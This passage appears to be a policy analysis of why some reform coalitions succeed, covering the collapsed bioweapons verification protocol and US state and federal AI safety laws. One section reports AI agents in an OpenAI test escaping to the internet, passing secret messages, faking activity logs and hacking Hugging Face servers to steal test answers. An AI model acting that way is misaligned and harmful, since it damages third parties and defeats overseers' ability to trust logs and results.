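In 1995, members of the biological treaty began negotiating a binding protocol to it. By early 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence laboratories, their highest-security laboratories and certain large production plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and could have investigated a suspected violation if its council agreed.

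On 25 July 2001, after 23 negotiating sessions, the chief American negotiator, Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that changes to it would not help (*Statement by the United States to the Ad Hoc Group*, 2001). He argued that it would do little to deter cheats and would put defence work and business secrets at risk. The talks ended that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The anthrax letters arrived that autumn. On the last day of a review conference in December, the United States also proposed closing down the negotiating process, and delegates suspended the meeting for almost a year (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

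Supporters of the protocol argued that it would make cheating harder and riskier, because a government with a secret programme would have to lie in its declarations every year and keep its account consistent during visits. Most did not claim that it would catch every cheat. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the original negotiations, similarly told a House hearing two weeks before the rejection that finishing the protocol, despite its clear faults, would leave "our security enhanced", among other results (hearing record, Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims 2001), by three British specialists, called the American decision a huge mistake.

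The strongest reply was that a weak inspection could be worse than none, because a cheat could point to a clean report. The United States may also have saved other governments from having to refuse. Several were withholding agreement until they won concessions that the Western countries would not have accepted, including looser controls on exports of biological equipment.

American drug companies opposed the routine visits. Their industry had backed the chemical treaty four years earlier, but biological inspections posed a greater risk to them. The value of a biotechnology product may lie in a single modified microbe, and a competitor who obtained a few cells from a swab could grow more. The companies also feared that a mistaken suspicion of weapons work would ruin a firm's reputation. FDA inspectors already entered their plants, but American law bound those inspectors to secrecy.

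Britain and other governments ran practice visits in the 1990s and concluded that managed access could protect such secrets. In 1999 the US Congress told the Clinton administration to hold trial visits too, but the administration held none. American drug companies therefore never had the experience that chemical companies got in West Virginia, and neither did the officials who had to decide whether the companies' fears were justified.

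### The talks up to December 2026

For the next two decades, members of the biological treaty met, exchanged information and avoided the subject of verification. In 2022 they set up a working group that could discuss it again. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the group set aside 10 of its 60 planned working days for compliance and verification.

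The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group decides by consensus, and it ended 2025 in a procedural deadlock. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because no delegation is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report. On the first day of the session, several delegations publicly refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private.

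The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to help poorer members with peaceful biology, and a further working group to discuss verification. Even if members adopted the whole draft, the treaty would therefore still have no inspectors. The United States has questioned whether the verification talks should consider legally binding measures, and Russia and Iran have raised objections to the draft in recent sessions. Members also disagree about export controls, as they did in 2001. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused sale, and exporters want to keep the decision to themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) listed this dispute among the hardest still to resolve.

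The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological treaty with an AI verification system, a pledge that Fluegel (2025) called unexpected. American diplomats then invited other countries to join, according to SIPRI. Software that searches trade records might have flagged Iraq's growth medium years earlier. But such a warning helps only if someone can investigate on site, and the United States is asking whether anything binding should be on the agenda. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological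 Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes combining remote monitoring with limited on-site checks and giving the country concerned a right of appeal. It would grade compliance on a scale instead of pass or fail.

### Industry or technology?

The drug companies' change of position suggests that technology explains much of the difference between the two treaties. The same associations supported inspection of chemical plants and opposed it at biological ones, so a general dislike of inspectors cannot explain their opposition. A visitor could carry away more from a biological plant, and a visit there could prove less.

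Technology only partly explains the difference between the two treaties, since Iraq's programme and the British practice visits both suggest that a modest inspection system could have made a large state biological weapons programme harder to hide. Chemical companies had spent a decade shaping rules that most of them could accept, and they stood to lose exports if their country stayed out. Drug companies, by contrast, joined the argument late, mostly to object, and would have lost no sales if the protocol failed. Negotiators could have tried to add a trade penalty, but many of the governments involved wanted fewer restrictions on biological trade.

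Even enthusiastic drug companies would probably not have saved the protocol in 2001. The Bush administration distrusted treaties of this kind, had its own biodefence projects to protect, and gave notice five months later that it was leaving the ABM Treaty. In 1997 industry support had given hesitant Republican senators a reason to vote for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it took a fixed date and 28 conditions to get that treaty to a vote. The protocol had no equivalent of that date, which had worked because the convention was going to start without the United States and staying out would have hurt American companies.

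## AI oversight in California, New York and Congress

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's transit-housing bills, also wrote what would have been the country's first AI safety law. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed a much weaker bill by Wiener a year later. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Congress has debated overriding the state laws, but by early December 2026 it had neither done so nor passed safety rules of its own.

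### How far the experts agree

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

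By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, is the nearest thing to a consensus document. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. It reviews the evidence on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but does not recommend particular laws. The first edition warned that rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to prevent the harm. Lawmakers have quoted this dilemma since.

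In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend less on the technology than on people and organisations, which change slowly. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

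This disagreement has hindered legislation less than one might expect. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report behind the law that Newsom signed. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree that governments know too little about what the companies are building. The ozone scientists whom Haas's contributors studied agreed on much more, including the remedy.

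### The bill Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first AI bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and remain able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, required yearly independent audits and created a state board to oversee developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (July 2025).

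Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom in a letter that the bill addressed hypothetical risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the shutdown rule would discourage people from building on open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he said the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. According to Lawfare, he also thought it would restrict all applications of frontier AI equally. An override would have required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

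Newsom then asked three experts to lead a working group on what the state should do: Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose more about safety and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

### What the legislature took out

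Wiener's second bill, SB 53, implemented the working group's recommendations. The Senate had voted 37 to 0 for an early version that dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July 2025, and lobbying then weakened them. The table draws on the July analysis, the same committee's September analysis (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

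| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer must say whether it can | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Developer must explain why it is releasing one | Developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
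| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No new liability | No new liability |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Companies with the main duties | Any that train a covered model | Those with revenue above $100 million a year | Those with revenue above $500 million a year |
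| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation by a developer that spent $1 billion on the computing to train a model. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties.

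At least one change strengthened the bill. The July text defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 100 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the signed law lowers the casualty threshold to 50. The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes those commitments legally binding.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late change to SB 53's whistleblower clause. The change removed less protection than the title suggests, because an older state law already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law, but it does not extend this to contractors or to engineers outside the safety team.

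The signed law kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing centre that would serve universities and start-ups. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three labour representatives to the 14-member group that plans it. CalCompute gave more organisations a reason to support the bill, and it costs the state little until legislators fund it.

### Who changed sides

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the amendments that removed the audits, which are dated 5 September 2025. The company had given SB 1047 only cautious support, and Anthropic (2025) contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It said that it and other leading companies already did most of what SB 53 required, and that without a law, competition might push them to disclose less. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that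 Anthropic also gave technical help with the bill.

Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Li publicly opposed SB 1047, then helped lead the group whose report shaped SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed SB 53, so the trade groups were more hostile to it than some of the companies it covers.

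Youth and safety groups sponsored SB 53, and unions and researchers backed it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, complained in *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, that the law required less of AI companies than of sandwich shops. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### An incident the law missed

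In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal cybersecurity test on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents found a software flaw that let them reach the internet. They left one another secret messages, faked parts of their activity logs and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

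OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The signed law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

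The July 2025 draft was broader. It covered any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", as an attack on another company's servers arguably did, and it covered deception even if the deception did not raise the risk of catastrophe. Narrowing the draft in September 2025 won over opponents, but it probably also kept the state from receiving its first important report.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack too. The bill might also have led to an audit with wider access than outside investigators got. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack with OpenAI's permission, but they had to agree not to study whether the company's safeguards or response were adequate, and they could examine only 18 days. Nobody can show that an audit would have prevented the attack, since yearly audits check whether a company follows its plan, and the plan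 might have missed the flaw.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that handled the bill, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI had opposed the law, but later that month it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. OpenAI's definition of a reportable event included only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack but not, for example, an agent that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests.

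### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by state Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's in most respects. The law firm Davis Polk lists the main differences:

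- Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- Large developers must register with the state's financial regulator and share the cost of a new office there.
- The office can write regulations, which no California agency can do on its own except to accept federal incident rules in place of the state's.
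- The act has no whistleblower protections.

The registration fee is somewhat like the user fees that drug companies pay, because the regulated companies fund their regulator. But developers did not negotiate review deadlines in return, and the fee has no expiry date.

New York has begun hiring staff and setting up procedures before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Spangler reported in September that Governor Hochul was also considering requiring an AI "kill switch", an idea that had helped defeat SB 1047 (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration site opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027 (Chip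 Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

### The industry's case against state rules

A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so in practice the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country. People in other states cannot vote for California's legislators. Wiener's housing laws rest on a similar argument, that a city's rules affect people who cannot vote there. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have asked for one national standard, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but backed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for them.

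The federal government also has expertise that states lack, especially on biological and nuclear weapons. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the Democrats who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the hack that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna wants a federal AI safety institute instead.

Another objection is that a state may regulate the wrong companies, because the threshold of 10^26 operations measures the size of a training run, and a smaller model may be just as dangerous. Newsom made this point in his veto message, and Anthropic accepts the threshold only as a starting point. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited reach, but argues that the law's value depends on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

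The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. New York rewrote its act to match California's, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours will meet both states' deadlines. Both laws let state officials accept federal incident reports once a federal standard is at least as strict. The two states still require separate filings, and more states could add their own, but so far the burden is modest for companies with revenue above $500 million a year.

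The strongest reply to the industry is that banning state laws without passing a federal law to replace them would leave no rules. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose such a ban, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

### Congress and the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to keep the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, then decided that the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since many senators had no reason to defend the ban once the compromise had collapsed. The Center for AI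 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says Cruz failed only narrowly.

Supporters tried again that autumn, and Congress again left the ban out. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration still needs to persuade a court or Congress to do so. By February 2026 the task force had shown no public sign of acting against any particular law (ML Strategies (2026)).

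The proposals changed in 2026. Earlier versions had offered the states and safety groups no federal safety rules in exchange for the ban. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later sponsored the pandemic preparedness renewal, released a 269-page draft that offered some. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms:

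1. Large developers would publish safety frameworks much like those in California.
2. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.
3. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use the models.
4. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

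Preemption here is a concession to the industry in return for accepting federal duties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. The three-year limit partly answers that objection, because the states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed preemption. Developers would have to ask for that renewal, giving safety groups another chance to bargain.

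In September Senate negotiators were considering stronger terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Companies could challenge that decision in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators were the Republican leader John Thune, Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat who co-sponsored the DNA screening bill. They had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

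Two other federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and an outline called the SAFE AI Act, had not become law by early December either. Meanwhile, the administration has acted without Congress. In June Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Anthropic, the government also issued an export-control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to two of the company's models. A successor can withdraw such orders as quickly as a president can issue them.

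### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides of the AI debate prepared for the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a national standard in place of state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which Carson helps lead and which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

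David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in such regulation, since SB 53 costs it little and requires its rivals to disclose as much as it does. But the law's main duties apply only to very large companies, so it does little to keep small ones out. Like Guarding Against Pandemics, Public First Action relies heavily on one donor, and its donor has a commercial stake in the result.

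Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, and that strong federal legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. Campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending to support him and $5 million to support his opponent, Connie Chan (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave him several hundred thousand dollars, a small share of the total. Unlike Carrick Flynn, the pandemic and AI specialist who lost in Oregon in 2022, Wiener already had a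 long record in office, so his win is little evidence of how much AI money can help a newcomer. From January he can vote on whether Congress should override the state law he wrote.

### The five questions

| Question | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Federal safety bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted? | Yes, September 2025 | Yes, final text March 2026 | No |
| Binding? | Yes, with fines | Yes, with fines and a registration duty | – |
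| Enforced? | One investigation by the attorney general | Not yet in force | – |
| Survived a test? | Congress has not overridden it | Too early | – |
| Changed what companies do? | Little evidence so far | Too early | – |

The California and New York laws both require companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risk and then follow that description, so a developer with a vague framework has little to violate. New York's act also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, according to Davis Polk, sets no penalty for making them.

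Outsiders will find it harder to check compliance with SB 53 than with the trial-reporting law. Campaigners could list overdue trials because the register was public, but California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will release only anonymised yearly totals. In both California and New York, only officials can sue a developer over a missing report, so private groups cannot enforce the requirement in court as Californians for Homeownership does with the housing laws.

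The law's effect on companies is the hardest to judge, because the largest developers published safety frameworks before California required them to. SB 53 may keep them from stopping. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules, and recommends that California ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The experts behind the law have spread out much as Haas would have predicted. One of the writers has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, and another, Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic.

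California's first official reports under its AI law are due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's act takes effect. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the incidents it has reviewed, the attorney general must report on whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology must assess whether the law still covers the right companies.

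## What the successful coalitions had in common

Expert agreement was never enough by itself in the nine cases outside AI. When it led to a working rule, the reformers had usually paid, recruited or bypassed an interest group that was blocking reform.

| Case | What experts agreed on | Main blocking interest | What the sides traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes near transit, California | More building slows rent growth | Cities and homeowners, at first also tenant groups and construction unions | Union labour on the tallest buildings, protection for rented homes, exempt counties |
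| Zoning in other states and Congress | The same | Suburban legislators and homeowners | Montana: a simpler planning system. Congress: no override of local zoning |
| Faster drug review | Reviews took too long | Drug companies, which had resisted fees | Company fees for FDA deadlines |
| Trial reporting | Unpublished trials mislead doctors | Companies and researchers wary of disclosure | No clear bargain, though the law exempts phase 1 trials |
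| Pandemic preparedness in Congress | Governments must pay for vaccines before an outbreak | No organised opponent; in 2021, rival programmes and a few centrists | Grants to every state; in 2022, most of the money |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Countries should share samples early and vaccines fairly | Governments with vaccine makers, and governments that supply samples | Samples for vaccines, on terms still open |
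| Nuclear tests and missiles | Fallout was a hazard; missile defences could make war likelier | Weapons laboratories and Republican senators | Underground testing in 1963, money for the weapons complex in 2010 |
| Chemical weapons | A ban needs factory inspections | Conservative senators | Protection for trade secrets, 28 Senate conditions |
| Biological weapons | Germ weapons should stay banned, with less agreement on inspections | The US government and drug companies | Nothing that satisfied either |

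The five questions give these results for the main rules.

| Rule | Enacted? | Binding? | Enforced? | Survived a test? | Changed much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 79, California | 2025 | Yes | Rulings and lawsuits have begun | Too early | Too early |
| Montana's zoning laws | 2023 | Yes | Too early | Yes, in court | Few homes yet |
| Federal housing act | 2026 | Mostly rewards | Penalty starts in 2028 | Too early | Too early |
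| Drug user fees | 1992 | Fees yes, deadlines no | Yes | Six renewals | Much faster reviews |
| Trial reporting | 2007 | Yes | No fines | Several governments | About 70% of likely covered trials report |
| Pandemic preparedness act (PAHPA) | 2006 | Few duties | Congress funds most of it | Lapsed in 2023 | Helped 95 products |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adopted, not in force | Not yet | – | – | No |
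| Partial test ban | 1963 | Yes | Each side watched the other | Yes | Cut fallout, not testing |
| Complete test ban | Not in force | No | Monitored | Under strain | Testing nearly stopped |
| Missile limits | From 1972 | Yes | Satellites, later inspectors | No, the last expired in 2026 | Limited arsenals for decades |
| Chemical weapons treaty | 1997 | Yes | Inspections | Yes, with violations | Declared stockpiles destroyed |
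| Biological weapons treaty | 1975 | Yes | No inspectors | Yes | Soviet programme grew anyway |

### Returning with a narrower bill

SB 79 is the best evidence for narrowing a bill to get it passed. Wiener saved its central rule, that developers may build apartments near stations whatever the city's zoning, by dropping some counties and sites from the bill. In the Econlib article, Jordan Ragusa explains that sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority, whereas people who want a repeal can offer only the old rule. He and Nathaniel Birkhead sorted 60 years of bills in Congress into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass.

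SB 79 gave up coverage, but narrowing a measure can also remove the part that would have changed behaviour. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and the weapons programmes hardly slowed. The PREVENT Pandemics Act created an office but left most of the money to later budgets.

### Paying the blocking interest

Side payments helped to pass SB 79, the FDA's user fees and the 1963 test ban treaty, but their later effects differed. The FDA's deadlines gave drug companies a reason to support the next renewal of the fees. Kennedy's promise of more underground tests gave the weapons laboratories a testing programme to defend, and so a reason to oppose the next treaty. Reformers should therefore consider whether a side payment will lead its recipient to support or oppose further reform in ten years, as well as how many votes it will win now.

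Payments can also be spread too thinly. Patashnik and Zelizer describe Model Cities, a 1960s programme meant to test intensive aid in a dozen poor cities. By the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible and the total funding had not grown. No group received enough to fight for it, and within a few years it was merged into another grant scheme. PAHPA's grants also went to every state, but health departments relied on them, and the grants continued past the act's expiry date.

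### Support from the regulated industry

Chemical companies' support gave hesitant senators a reason to vote for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would send inspectors into American factories. Drug companies opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has none. The contrast suggests that industry support matters, but companies may also be more likely to support a reform they expect to pass. The chemical companies expected a ban sooner or later and wanted to help write it. Companies have less reason to do that when a bill looks doomed.

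Industry support also gives companies influence over the terms of reform. Drug companies negotiate user fees directly with the FDA, while patient groups attend separate meetings. Reforms can also pass without the support of those they regulate. Zoning reform regulates cities, and California's legislature overrode its cities' opposition. Montana did better by winning its cities over, because their association then defended the laws in court.

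### Votes from both parties

Frances Lee and James Curry found that over 30 years the majority party in Congress clearly achieved only 10 of its 254 priorities without support from the minority, according to the University of Maryland. Cross-party votes also seem to protect a law after it passes, and Patashnik noted in his Niskanen Center interview that this protection does not depend on the total number of votes. A party that loses a vote has the staff, money and motive to keep fighting.

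However, legislators of both parties readily vote for laws that impose few duties, so some of these laws last because nobody has much reason to fight them. Project BioShield passed the Senate 99 to 0 and put no new duties on companies. Broad support doesn't always protect a measure that imposes strict limits. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2, but a single president later withdrew the United States from it.

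### A built-in renewal date

The user fees and PAHPA both came up for renewal, but only the fees had organised groups that would suffer if Congress did nothing. This fits Patashnik's advice in the interview. He would put short time limits on programmes whose beneficiaries will fight for them, such as dental cover for pensioners, and make the rest as permanent as possible. Where that can't be done, he would aim for at least ten years, because a new programme may need that long to become established.

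Reformers can also set an expiry date for something they want to end. The 1978 law that deregulated American airlines set one for the board that had shielded them from competition. Most of Montana's 2025 concession to the homeowners who had sued expires in 2027.

### Private rules before the law

Medical journal editors pushed companies into registering their trials three years before Congress required it, which made the law easier to accept. The editors could impose a sanction that researchers cared about.

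DNA suppliers had no such gatekeeper. Leading companies screened orders voluntarily, but a company that skipped screening could sell more cheaply, and no federal statute yet covers private buyers. Private rules also tend to cover whatever is easiest to accept. The editors' rule required sponsors to register trials but not to post results, which is the duty they still neglect.

### Acting fast after a disaster

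Crises helped BioShield, the first PAHPA and the 1963 test ban treaty, but none of them was improvised. Negotiators wrote the treaty in ten days, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been arguing about test bans for nearly five years. Hope for Homeowners, which Congress wrote during the mortgage crisis, shows the danger of inventing a remedy under pressure.

Laws passed in a crisis may also lose support once the crisis ends. In a 2015 post on the London School of Economics blog, Ragusa and Birkhead reported that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 crash, to argue during a boom that the danger had passed. BARDA has avoided this for 20 years, partly because bird flu and Covid kept creating new work for it, and partly because manufacturers depend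 on its contracts.

### Protest and technical negotiators

The AIDS movement is the clearest case for combining expertise with public pressure. Demonstrators closed the FDA's headquarters, and activists who had learned the science took seats on the committees that designed trials. Scientists and worried parents together pushed governments towards the 1963 nuclear test ban. Residents who didn't want nuclear warheads near Seattle or Chicago helped strategists who opposed missile defence for more abstract reasons.

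These partners wanted different things. Once the fallout stopped, most parents did not object to underground tests. In 1994 TAG's specialists asked for more proof before the FDA approved a new class of drugs, and other activists attacked them for it. Protest also depends on people who already feel the harm, and future pandemic victims don't feel it yet. Guarding Against Pandemics had money and lobbyists but few supporters who would have marched for it, and the best-known popular campaign over the WHO treaty opposed the treaty.

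### Removing restrictions and imposing them

Zoning reform and faster drug approval let people do something that a rule had stopped or delayed. Trial reporting rules and weapons bans create duties, so somebody has to keep checking that people comply.

When a government removes a restriction, someone usually profits from using the new freedom and so helps carry out the reform. In Palo Alto, developers hurried to file applications before the city's own limits took effect. Rules that require posting the results of failed trials lack this help, because nobody makes money by posting them.

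Accelerated approval gave companies a freedom and a duty in one rule. Because the agency, companies and drugs were the same for both, it is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison. Companies quickly used the freedom to sell drugs based on surrogate endpoints. Many fell behind on the confirmatory trials they were required to run afterwards, and Congress took 30 years to strengthen the rule.

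The two groups overlap. SB 79 frees landowners by restricting cities, and because cities have looked hard for exclusions, the state housing department has to police them much as a regulator would. The user fees sped up drug review by putting pressure on the FDA.

The winning strategies still differed. Zoning reformers could exempt a county and lose only the homes that developers would have built there. Exemptions are riskier in a ban because the forbidden activity can move to wherever it is still allowed, as nuclear testing moved underground after 1963. Exemptions for small users did little harm to the chemical weapons treaty, since an army needs tonnes of nerve agent. Campaigns to impose a duty did best when staying outside it carried a penalty. Chemical companies stood to lose exports, researchers who did not comply could not publish in leading journals, and laboratories that buy unscreened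 DNA can now lose their federal grants.

In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) argued that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or overreach, which suggests that new duties are harder to sustain. Prohibition fits this pattern. Mayhew and Yan found that the main argument against it in Congress, before it took effect, was that governments could not make people comply, and the country repealed it in 1933. Trial sponsors never needed to campaign for the repeal of their own duties, because the FDA was not fining anyone.

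### What studies of lasting laws and treaties add

Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish reforms that dismantle an old institution from "layering", which adds a new rule on top of it. Airline deregulation abolished the board that had run the old system. The 1986 tax reform did not change how Congress wrote tax laws, and the loopholes returned. SB 79 is vulnerable by this test because cities keep their zoning powers and can use them to work around the state's rule. Montana's planning act went further by replacing the old procedure for approving projects.

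The Inflation Reduction Act has been a difficult test of Patashnik's larger claim that a law lasts when it creates supporters with a stake in it. Ragusa thought the law had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024, because companies and Republican districts were gaining from its subsidies. But in 2025 Congress cut the law's grant and loan programmes heavily and set many of its tax credits to end sooner. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* counted 14 sitting Republicans who had asked their leaders to keep the energy credits, and all 14 voted for the bill that cut them.

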